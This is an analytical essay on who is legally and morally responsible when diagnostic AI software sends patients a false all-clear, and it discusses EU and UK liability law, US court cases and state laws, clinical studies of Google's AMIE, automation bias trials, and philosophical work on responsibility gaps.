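If the woman presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. She might ask for the score, the results of the developer's tests on tumours near bone, and any reports of similar misses. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the software was defective. It would also presume a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it had obviously malfunctioned.

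Once she had established a defect, the court would also presume that it caused her harm if the harm was typical of such a defect. If technical complexity made the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, she would only have to show that it was likely. The developer could try to rebut any of these presumptions. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict that defence.

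The presumptions help more with proving what went wrong in the software than with proving how the error affected the patient's health. The woman would still have to deal with evidence that the tumour grew slowly and that seven weeks made no difference. If the delay cut her chance of recovery from 80% to 70%, she probably couldn't show that it changed the outcome, but Wei and colleagues note that France, Italy and many US states can compensate a patient for the lost chance itself.

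The directive applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. It would normally apply to a clinic only if the clinic had substantially modified the software. Otherwise the clinic's liability depends on national law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. Patients suing a hospital may still have an advantage because, according to Wei and colleagues, hospitals usually face claims in contract, where the law typically presumes fault and requires the defendant to prove it was diligent.

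Hospitals will also have to keep better evidence. The EU's AI Act requires hospitals that deploy high-risk AI to monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, according to Cognizant. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Six months would have been long enough for the woman with the cough, but it would be too short for a patient whose retinopathy came to light at the next screening a year later.

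### The gap in England and Wales

An English patient has a weaker claim. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act, though Phillips says the position isn't entirely settled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. In a consultation draft early in 2026, it concluded that the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially not AI supplied on its own. The final statement is due in July.

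This makes the woman's rights depend on how the software was delivered. She could probably bring a strict liability claim against the manufacturer if the software came built into the clinic's X-ray machine, but she would have to prove negligence if the clinic subscribed to the same software as a cloud service. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to a patient, or why a developer should be able to choose its liability by choosing how to deliver the program.

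The taskforce still sees merit in negligence law because it is flexible enough for a court to divide blame between a developer and a clinic. That flexibility doesn't help a patient who can't find out how the software works, and English law has no equivalent of the EU's new presumptions for AI. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review product liability.

### The Alabama case

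Bettelheim reports that a US developer avoided liability in a wrongful death case because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The case, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023, involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities.

The patient was presumably not a party to that agreement, so it is a little surprising that it could matter so much. The agreement makes sense as a description of how the work was divided. The developer supplied information, and a doctor, acting between the software and the patient, used their own judgment to make the decision. Many developers' contracts contain similar language.

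The defence should be much weaker when no doctor makes the decision. The software licence in the hypothetical clinic could still say that doctors make the final decisions, even though the product is meant to remove that step. A developer that advertises reports produced without a radiologist would have trouble persuading a court that it expected one to review them. Alabama's ruling also does not bind other states.

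Developers could adapt the licence clause to make the clinic's medical director responsible for deciding which messages to switch on. Because a doctor would actually be making that decision, the clause might well protect the developer from claims about the communication level, though hardly from claims about the software's accuracy. Liability would move to the clinic, not to the treating doctor. A developer might also add a line to each message saying that it is not a diagnosis and that the patient should see a doctor. The developer of a chatbot in Ghana that tells people to see a nurse could perhaps rely on such a line. But the clinic's message told the woman that she needed no follow-up, so small print saying the opposite would not help its developer much.

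A developer could also keep the defence by having a doctor nominally approve each normal result, with only a few seconds to do so. The doctor would then be the "liability sink" that critics describe, and the patient would be no safer. If courts accept this approval as a doctor's decision, the Alabama rule will reward developers for designing systems this way.

### Contracts that push the cost back

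A contract can undo even a clear rule that the developer must pay. If a court orders the developer to compensate the woman, but the clinic has agreed to indemnify the developer against patients' claims, the clinic bears the cost. In a small practice, that cost falls on the doctor who owns it. KevinMD's opinion piece *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) complains that clinicians click through terms of service that put the risk of the model's mistakes on them.

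A hospital can instead ask the developer to indemnify it. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* calls the present a buyer's market and advises health care providers to negotiate for indemnification, adequate developer insurance and an exemption from the disclaimers in the developer's terms of use. Vendors may resist broad indemnities, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. Saenz, Abràmoff and colleagues expect developers to seek caps on what they owe the hospital and indemnities for harm that is the hospital's fault. A hospital can also sue for breach of contract if the software doesn't meet the agreed specifications, but that claim belongs to the hospital, not the patient.

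Who ends up paying depends more on bargaining power than on control. A large hospital group may get its indemnity, while a two-doctor clinic that buys the same software gets the standard terms. This is a serious problem for the argument that liability gives the right party a reason to prevent errors, because the incentive falls on whoever ends up paying. It also explains why the AMA targets the clauses. The EU directive solves part of the problem. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, and it can't pay that person less because the clinic was also at fault. Companies can still largely decide among themselves how to divide the cost.

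Compulsory insurance would protect patients from a different risk, that the developer has no money to pay a claim. It could also improve the software, since an insurer that expects to pay for confident errors would want to know how often they happen. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, already has malpractice insurance for its AI. But a policy with a low limit, or one that excludes messages sent without review, would be of little use to the woman.

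### Higher prices and withdrawn products

Developers will pass on at least some of the cost. If one cleared X-ray in 10,000 led to a payment of $300,000, the developer would need another $30 per X-ray to cover it. The invented clinic saves only $20 per X-ray, so it would go back to its radiologists. If the rate were one in 100,000, the extra cost would be $3, and the service would still be worth having. A higher price is not in itself an argument against developer liability, because the harm costs the same without it, and patients bear that cost instead. Radiologists miss tumours too, and their fees already include the cost of insuring against that.

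A better objection is that liability could drive useful products off the market. A patient with diabetes is worse off with no eye screening than with screening that misses some disease. If a developer withdrew its software for fear of claims, the Tanzanian clinics where nobody can read an X-ray would have no one to replace it. The company behind LumineticsCore has accepted liability and stayed on the market for years, but its product checks for only one disease, using a few photographs of the eyes. A symptom chatbot can be wrong about almost anything, so its maker would find the risk much harder to estimate or insure.

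Developers might also respond by making their software more cautious. A company that pays for missed tumours but not for unnecessary referrals has a reason to make its software refer more patients to doctors. Some extra caution would be welcome, but with too much, doctors would spend their time on healthy people and the software would save them very little. Doctors who fear lawsuits already order tests that patients don't need.

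Unclear liability also creates problems for developers and hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey of Europe, published in November 2025, in which legal uncertainty was the leading barrier to adopting AI and only four countries had liability standards for AI errors. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor and co-author of a report on medical AI that Medical Brief covered, said that courts are well equipped to resolve the legal issues but need time to do so, and that the uncertainty raises costs for everyone who develops or adopts AI. Developers that know they are liable can at least buy insurance and set their prices accordingly.

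### Doctors who bear no risk

If developers pay for every error, doctors may take less care. Wei and colleagues model this for a doctor who can accept or reject a recommendation from a system that gives no explanation and is right with probability *p*. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation pays the full cost of the harm, *L*. A doctor who accepts a wrong one pays a share, *S*, and the manufacturer pays the rest. The doctor pays nothing in the other two cases.

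Suppose an AI system's recommendation is right with probability *p*, and a doctor pays *S* for accepting a wrong recommendation and *L* for rejecting a right one. The expected cost of agreeing is (1 − *p*) × *S*, and the expected cost of disagreeing is *p* × *L*, so agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *L*). If the doctor pays the full cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, and that cost equals *L*, the system has to be right more than half the time before agreeing is cheaper. If the doctor pays half, the threshold falls to a third. If the manufacturer pays all of that cost, a doctor who cares only about liability should agree with any system, however inaccurate it is.

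This is a model, not an observation of real doctors, who also care about their patients and usually have their own view. Nearly all the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed said they would form that view before looking at the AI's advice. But the model does show a danger in protecting doctors who follow AI while leaving them liable when they overrule it. The AMA's policy partly avoids this danger because it would also protect doctors who reject the advice.

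When an AI system sends its result directly to the patient, the doctor has no recommendation to accept or reject, so moving liability for the message to the developer and the clinic can't make the doctor read it less carefully. It could still affect what the doctor does before and after the message is sent. A law that released doctors from any claim involving AI would weaken the legal reason to tell a patient with a cough to keep her appointment. A narrower rule would release the doctor from liability for the software's error but keep the ordinary duty to give competent advice. The patient could then claim against the developer for the false message, against the clinic for sending it to someone with symptoms, and against her doctor only if the doctor had known about the cough and failed to tell her to come back.

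## The case for a doctor's review before every diagnosis is sent

The woman in the invented case can bring claims only because a false message reached her. People who want a doctor to review every diagnosis before it is sent would rather stop such messages than argue about who pays damages. Their rule would also make it easier to say who is accountable, because a doctor would have made the final decision.

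At its annual meeting in June, the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. It considers physician oversight essential in every use of AI in patient care. The policies deal with software that advises doctors or helps insurers decide what to cover, not with messages to patients. But the AMA opposes letting autonomous or semi-autonomous systems replace a physician's review of coverage decisions, so it would presumably also oppose letting software tell a patient, without a physician's review, that she doesn't need a CT scan.

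Requiring doctors to approve every diagnosis is in tension with the AMA's liability framework from October, which argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from AI they don't control. The two positions are compatible only if doctors have the time and information to review properly, and if developers remain liable for their software's errors.

### g-AMIE: the AI takes the history, the doctor releases the diagnosis

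AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research chatbot for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, July 2025) presented a version called g-AMIE, which questions the patient but leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), by two members of the same team, explains that providing diagnoses and treatment plans is a regulated activity, so a licensed professional has to approve them before the patient hears them.

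The patient types answers to g-AMIE's questions about symptoms, medicines and medical history. Once g-AMIE has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it generates further questions to narrow the list, then summarises the conversation for the patient to correct. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, the reply was that g-AMIE couldn't discuss specific possibilities at that point.

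A third program writes a note for the doctor, with the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor reads the drafts alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can do this hours after the conversation.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the process on 60 scripted cases. Actors went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, 20 in each group, had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE against giving advice and write the note and the message themselves. Another 20 doctors, with more experience, reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. The researchers told these reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient. A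 separate panel of 19 doctors rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor released the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewing doctor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

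The comparison probably understates what the human groups can do, because they had no training in this unusual workflow, and doctors in particular learn to link taking a history with making a diagnosis. The patients were actors, the conversations were text only, and Google's parent company funded the study.

The results in the last row of the table count against review. The reviewing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The panel also judged that in 26 cases the doctor hadn't edited the message to the patient appropriately. The reviewers had no training for the task, though they consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up and often added safety advice, which is hard to score. Even so, Vedadi and colleagues concluded that oversight did not reliably improve the diagnoses.

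Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human groups' cases because its notes were longer, and in interviews they described reviewing as demanding.

That time saving is unlikely to carry over to X-rays. With g-AMIE, the doctor skips the conversation, which is the slow part. But to properly check a "normal" chest X-ray, a doctor has to look at the whole image, which is the work the invented clinic bought its software to avoid.

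### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a large primary care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the chat, AMIE told them which diagnoses were possible, as something to discuss with their doctor. The patients heard these possible diagnoses before their doctor did.

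A second doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. This supervisor had to stop the chat if the patient or someone else was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused serious distress, if something in the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. They also paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working.

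The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. They stepped in with a remark three times, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. With a sample this small, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, and patients who know that a doctor is watching may behave differently.

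Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's suggestions with the diagnosis in each patient's record eight weeks after the appointment. AMIE's first suggestion was right for 55 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its full list of up to seven included the right diagnosis for 88. Doctors who rated the diagnoses without knowing their source found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's and the clinic's, but considered the clinic's plans more practical and better value. AMIE's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so a reviewer could not safely have skipped the cases in which it was most confident.

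This is close to autonomous disclosure, except that a doctor supervises live, which is possible but takes one doctor's full attention for each patient. Ordinary review, in which the treating doctor was supposed to receive the transcript before the appointment, worked less well. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, the doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read it, partly because research staff had to email each transcript from a separate system. A rule that holds back the diagnosis until a doctor has read it would have prevented this failure, but those patients would have had to wait.

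Other services review replies soon after sending them instead of before. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. A patient may still read a wrong reply, but a doctor should correct it soon afterwards.

### Laws that turn on review

California law gives clinics a reason to have a health care provider review what their AI writes. *AB-3030 Health care services* (California Legislature, 2024) requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to say so in the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The clinic can leave out both the notice and the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the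 message.

The law doesn't require review or define it. Five seconds of a nurse's time on each message would seem to count as review, in which case the patient would lose the warning and gain very little. The law also covers only generative AI, so it probably doesn't apply to X-ray software that chooses between two fixed sentences. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) still listed the notice requirement as existing law in August.

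A second California law, AB 1979, goes further and applies from January 1, 2027. Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots* explains that clinics may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals. They may still send automated messages that involve no professional judgment, such as a notice that a patient's record has changed. The invented clinic could probably send the woman an automated notice that a new result was in her record, but not an automated message that her X-ray was normal and she needed no follow-up. It is unclear how the ban applies to LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised to make its diagnosis without a doctor.

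If a physician breaks the law, the case goes to the state medical board, and licensing boards can seek an injunction against unlicensed practice, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

The law is weaker on systems that advise doctors. An earlier version would have required clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the AI's output. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reports that lawmakers deleted that requirement in July. Clinics now need only take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still use their own judgment, which doesn't guarantee that they will. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes human review as part of a new baseline for health care AI in California, but this wording doesn't seem to support a claim that strong.

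The California Radiological Society, whose members would presumably do much of the reviewing, was among the groups that opposed AB 1979 unless lawmakers amended it. Opponents thought the bill was too rigid for tools already in wide use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and, on the same day, vetoed SB 903, a stricter bill on psychotherapy, as too broad. The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that opponents of SB 903 had complained that clinicians would constantly have to sign off on even routine AI activity.

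The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all records created with it, to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell patients that they use it. The state can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a deliberate one. The current Texas Health and Safety Code's *Artificial Intelligence in Electronic Health Record* (2026) sets the same conditions.

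But the Texas law doesn't specify when the review must happen, so a clinic could apparently send the message on Monday evening and have a doctor check the record on Tuesday. That would have been far better for the woman than seven weeks, as long as someone then rang to tell her to keep her appointment. But she would still have spent a night believing the message, and supporters of review want the check done before it is sent.

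### Does review catch errors?

A doctor's review before a diagnosis is sent helps only if the doctor notices what the software got wrong. Doctors who see a confident recommendation before making their own assessment often miss its errors, even when they know that AI makes mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in NEJM AI, tested this on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each physician was in, scored the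 answers.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about twice as large. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

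An earlier experiment on mammograms is more like the case of the woman's X-ray. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 images with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

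If the invented clinic's reviewers did no better than these radiologists, they would catch between 20 and 45 of every 100 confident errors. This is a rough guide, because rating a mammogram is a different task from finding a tumour on a chest X-ray. Both experiments also included far more errors than a good product would make. A reviewer who sees one error in a thousand images might well be less alert than one who sees three in ten, so the real figure could be lower. Withholding the system's uncertain predictions would not remove any confident errors.

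Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that doctors also seem to defer more when an AI's output is hard to check. A tumour partly hidden by a collarbone, for example, is hard to check. The review adds that the AI's explanations don't consistently help and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

A review that catches 20 errors in 100 still helps those 20 patients. The danger is that everyone will trust the 80 wrong diagnoses it misses. A patient who hears that a doctor has checked her X-ray has more reason to cancel a follow-up appointment than if she knew only software had seen it. A doctor who approves a diagnosis in ten seconds would also become a liability sink, taking the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

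### What waiting costs patients

In the United States, federal rules push clinics to release most test results to patients online as soon as they are ready, so patients often read a result before their doctor does. A radiologist has written the report on a scan, but a blood test result may reach the patient with no clinician's comment. A rule that delayed only the AI's results would therefore need a reason to treat them as more dangerous. The best reason is that a laboratory value leaves open what to do next, whereas "you need no follow-up" directs the patient not to seek further care.

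Patients waiting for a doctor's review may still consult AI. Almost a quarter of the patients in the AMIE clinic study had already used a chatbot to ask about their own health. A worried patient whose X-ray is in a queue can ask one about her cough that evening. In interviews, the clinic's doctors said patients who had talked to AMIE arrived better organised and less anxious than patients who had searched online by themselves.

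For most people with a normal X-ray, review means a longer wait for good news. Suppose the invented clinic sends 10,000 messages, ten of them false, and review delays each message by a day. If the reviewers catch three of the ten errors, and each error would have delayed treatment by seven weeks, review prevents 147 days of delayed treatment but adds 10,000 days of waiting. Review is worthwhile if a day's delay in treating a tumour is at least 68 times as bad as a day's wait for a normal result. Many people would say that it is, but the answer depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy and speed. If they catch six errors and take two hours, review prevents about 24 times as much treatment delay for each day of waiting it adds.

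Delay matters more when the result is abnormal and someone has to act on it. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) examines X-rays that show whether a feeding tube has reached a patient's stomach. Up to 3% of these tubes end up in the airways, and up to 40% of those cases lead to complications. Nobody would want an alert about such a tube to wait for approval. A clinic could reasonably let software send alerts immediately but require a doctor's approval before it reports a normal result.

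Requiring a doctor's review is much easier to defend in a Boston hospital than in places with no doctor, such as the Tanzanian tuberculosis clinics. It might be possible to send the images to a radiologist in a city, but if not, the rule leaves patients with no result instead of an unreviewed one.

### Making the review better

Supporters of review can accept all this evidence and reply that clinics can improve poor reviews as long as reviews take place. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, provides some evidence that reviews can be improved. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light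 and a score calculated from three other AI models' ratings. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The improvement is modest, and the lights fail when the other models miss the same tumour. The doctor then sees a green light and has even less reason to look behind the collarbone.

Another option is for the doctor to judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built such a system and tested it in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess the case independently, and the AI then synthesises the two assessments. This should keep the AI's answer from influencing the doctor's first impression. But it takes about as long as working without the software, so a clinic hoping to save radiologists' time would have little reason to buy the product.

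A clinic can also test its reviewers by adding X-rays that show known tumours to the queue, each labelled "normal" with high confidence, and counting how many the doctors catch. If they caught almost none, the clinic would know that their approval offered very little protection, and could give them more time or fewer images.

The second half of the reply is less fair. A clinic that sends messages without review can check a sample of them afterwards and use what it finds to correct the software or raise the threshold. But the patient has already read the message by then, and the woman with the cough may have cancelled her appointment.

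## Can a doctor be responsible for a message never seen?

The woman's doctor found out about the false message seven weeks after she did. People who hold the treating doctor accountable think the doctor can still be responsible for it. Those who hold the developer and the clinic accountable think it is unfair to blame someone who had no part in sending it. Supporters of review would avoid the problem by having a doctor see every message before the patient does. This disagreement is about moral responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame for something. Courts decide a different question in negligence claims.

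### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, her injury doesn't seem to be his fault, unless he should have known what the button did.

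On the evening of the message, the woman's doctor met neither condition. The message went out without the doctor doing anything, and the doctor didn't know what it said or that it was wrong. If the doctor is to blame, it must be for something they did at another time. Suppose the doctor had switched on the automatic messages six months earlier. The doctor controlled that choice but could not have known then about this woman or her tumour.

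Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be to blame for a harm. Some think a person is to blame for someone's broken arm, for example, only if they believed that this kind of injury might follow. Others think it is enough if they believed that someone might get hurt. A doctor who lets software tell patients that their X-rays are normal probably meets both conditions for blame. Even without knowing which patients will be affected, the doctor can work out that the software will sometimes be wrong and that a patient with cancer may then get treatment late.

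### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. He starts from the ordinary rule for tools. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects a candle to do that. The rule works because users know from the instructions, written or implied, what the tool will do, and so have control over it.

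Matthias thinks learning machines break this rule. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts or rules. Some systems also keep learning after sale, so their behaviour comes to depend on where people use them. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do in a given case. If blame requires control, and control requires predicting what the machine will do, there will be harms for which nobody can justly be blamed. Society must either give up these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

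One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms as a result. A patient who wrongly hears that they have cancer can suffer badly, but Matthias doesn't think the programmer is responsible, because the programmer chose the less harmful kind of error and made the system's limits clear. An expert can't check each diagnosis either, because the system is meant for places with no experienced pathologist.

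The argument is weaker for the products that now make diagnoses on their own. The makers of LumineticsCore froze the software before its trial, so the tested version did not keep learning from patients. A developer of frozen X-ray software still can't interpret its weights, but can run it on a thousand images with tumours near the collarbone and count the tumours it misses. Mishra goes further in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, arguing that people can use medical AI accountably without any explanation of how it reached its answer.

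Matthias anticipates the point about testing in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. This seems wrong. A surgeon who offers an operation that kills one patient in a hundred can't say which patient will die, but is plainly responsible for offering it. The surgeon took a known risk with other people's lives and should be able to give a reason for it, even though the death rate doesn't make the surgeon guilty of anything when a patient dies.

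Matthias comes close to accepting this, because he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. There may still be a real responsibility gap for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed, such as one that appears only with a rare implant on one model of scanner. But missing a tumour behind a bone is a familiar mistake, and a reasonable test would have revealed it.

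### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different problem, in which many people had control and the blame went to someone who had little. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

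Her main examples come from outside medicine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they inferred its level from another tank and got it wrong. Managers had known about a clogging pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, but the press blamed human error. In aviation, the US rule that makes the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft has stayed the same for decades while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Japan's rule that the physician has final responsibility for the diagnosis could likewise stay the same while AI takes over more of the diagnostic work.

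This is the moral side of the "liability sink" that critics of doctors' liability describe, although Elish writes about public blame, not about who pays damages. She does not think it happens every time. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. It signalled that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so the operator gave another. The only sign operators had of the error was that patients said they felt pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer.

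The woman's doctor knew no more than those operators did, but the blame may not go to the developer this time. The Therac-25 had a fault, whereas X-ray software that misses her tumour may be working as designed. The Therac-25 accidents also became public only after months of inquiries had identified the cause, but the woman will see her doctor before anyone has investigated.

### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

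A driver who is too drunk to brake in time has no real control at the moment of the crash. We still blame him, because he had control when he started drinking with his car keys in his pocket. Philosophers call this tracing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that a person can have derivative responsibility for something if they failed a condition for responsibility at the time but met it at a suitable earlier time. On this view, the doctor who switched on the messages is responsible for the false one in roughly the way the driver is responsible for the crash, though the doctor had a much better excuse for the original choice.

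Tracing can hold a person responsible only for what they could reasonably have foreseen when they made their choice. If the clinic later lowers the threshold from 99% to 98% without telling the doctor, the extra errors can't be traced to the doctor's decision. The same is true if an update from the developer makes the software worse at finding small tumours.

A harder case is the doctor who switched the system on without asking how often it was wrong. Ignorance excuses John only if he isn't to blame for it, and he might be to blame if, for instance, he threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread. But some philosophers ask whether John knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. If he didn't, he has an excuse for that too, and we have to look for an earlier choice that he knew was wrong. Often there won't be one, so the philosophers who make this argument conclude that people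 deserve far less blame than we usually think.

The argument is hard to refute in general, but it doesn't help a doctor much. A common reply is that people can be to blame for not finding out what they could and should have, even if it never occurred to them to check. Finding out what a test does before giving it to patients is part of a doctor's job. Mishra also shows that a model's average accuracy isn't enough, because a physician judging how far to trust it in a particular case needs its accuracy for the narrowest relevant group anyone has measured. For the woman, that might be people with a persistent cough rather than everyone who has a chest X-ray.

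### Two doctors

Suppose Dr Adams owns the invented clinic. Adams read the developer's test results before buying the software and knows that about one in 1,000 of its "normal" messages will be false. The clinic sends 10,000 of these messages a year, so Adams expects ten patients a year to get a false all-clear. The woman with the cough is one of them. The clinic saves $20 per X-ray, or $200,000 a year.

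Adams meets both conditions because the choice was free and Adams knew what would follow from it, except which patients would be affected. Adams is therefore responsible for exposing patients to this risk and for the ten resulting false messages. Whether Adams deserves blame depends on the alternative. If the radiologists who used to read the images wrongly cleared 12 patients a year, the software made patients safer, and it is difficult to see what Adams did wrong by using it. If they wrongly cleared three, Adams accepted seven more late diagnoses a year in exchange for $200,000, and those seven patients could fairly resent it.

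Adams's clearest fault, it seems to me, was to let the software send a patient with symptoms a message saying she needed no follow-up. That was a fault even if the software is more accurate than the radiologists. The clinic could easily have kept people with a cough out of the automatic service.

Dr Baker works at a hospital that turned on the same software for all outpatients. Baker learned of it from an email and can't change the threshold, reword the messages or take a patient out of the service. Baker is not responsible for the false message, even if Baker knew the error rate as well as Adams did, because Baker didn't choose the risk and made no earlier decision that led to the message. Some philosophers add that people are to blame only if they believed they had an acceptable alternative. Baker could have resigned, but the messages would have gone out anyway. The managers who chose the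 system are in Adams's position and are responsible for the same things.

Baker is still responsible for their own conduct. If Baker knew about the cough and the automatic messages, Baker should have told the woman to come back whatever the message said. If Baker had already seen two patients with false messages and reported neither message, Baker has some responsibility for the third.

Many real doctors are somewhere between the two. One may have sat on the committee that approved the software. Another may have had a button for taking patients out of the service and never used it. That button gives the doctor some control and therefore some responsibility, but a hospital could also add it mainly to blame the doctor later. I would give the button little weight if the messages are on by default and the doctor has 30 patients to see that day.

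### Sharing the responsibility

Adams's decision doesn't excuse the developer. If the developer trained the software on very few images of tumours behind bone and didn't disclose this, the developer is responsible for that, and Adams could only act on the figures available. Several people can be responsible for the same harm, and one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

Shared responsibility is a popular answer. *Preparing future dentists for artificial intelligence*, a survey in China, found that most respondents chose to share responsibility for errors involving AI among developers, doctors and medical organisations. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews about a heart disease tool, in which mostly patients suggested sharing responsibility. The paper adds that few writers have said how clinicians and developers should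 divide it.

The dentistry study makes developers responsible for the data, training and testing, clinicians for assessing and communicating with patients, and organisations for how they introduce, supervise and restrict the tool. This division works well for an assistive system. When software discloses results autonomously, it takes over some of the communication, so the clinician has to be responsible for less. An organisation that let the tool write to patients with symptoms restricted it too little, and should take on the responsibility the clinician no longer has.

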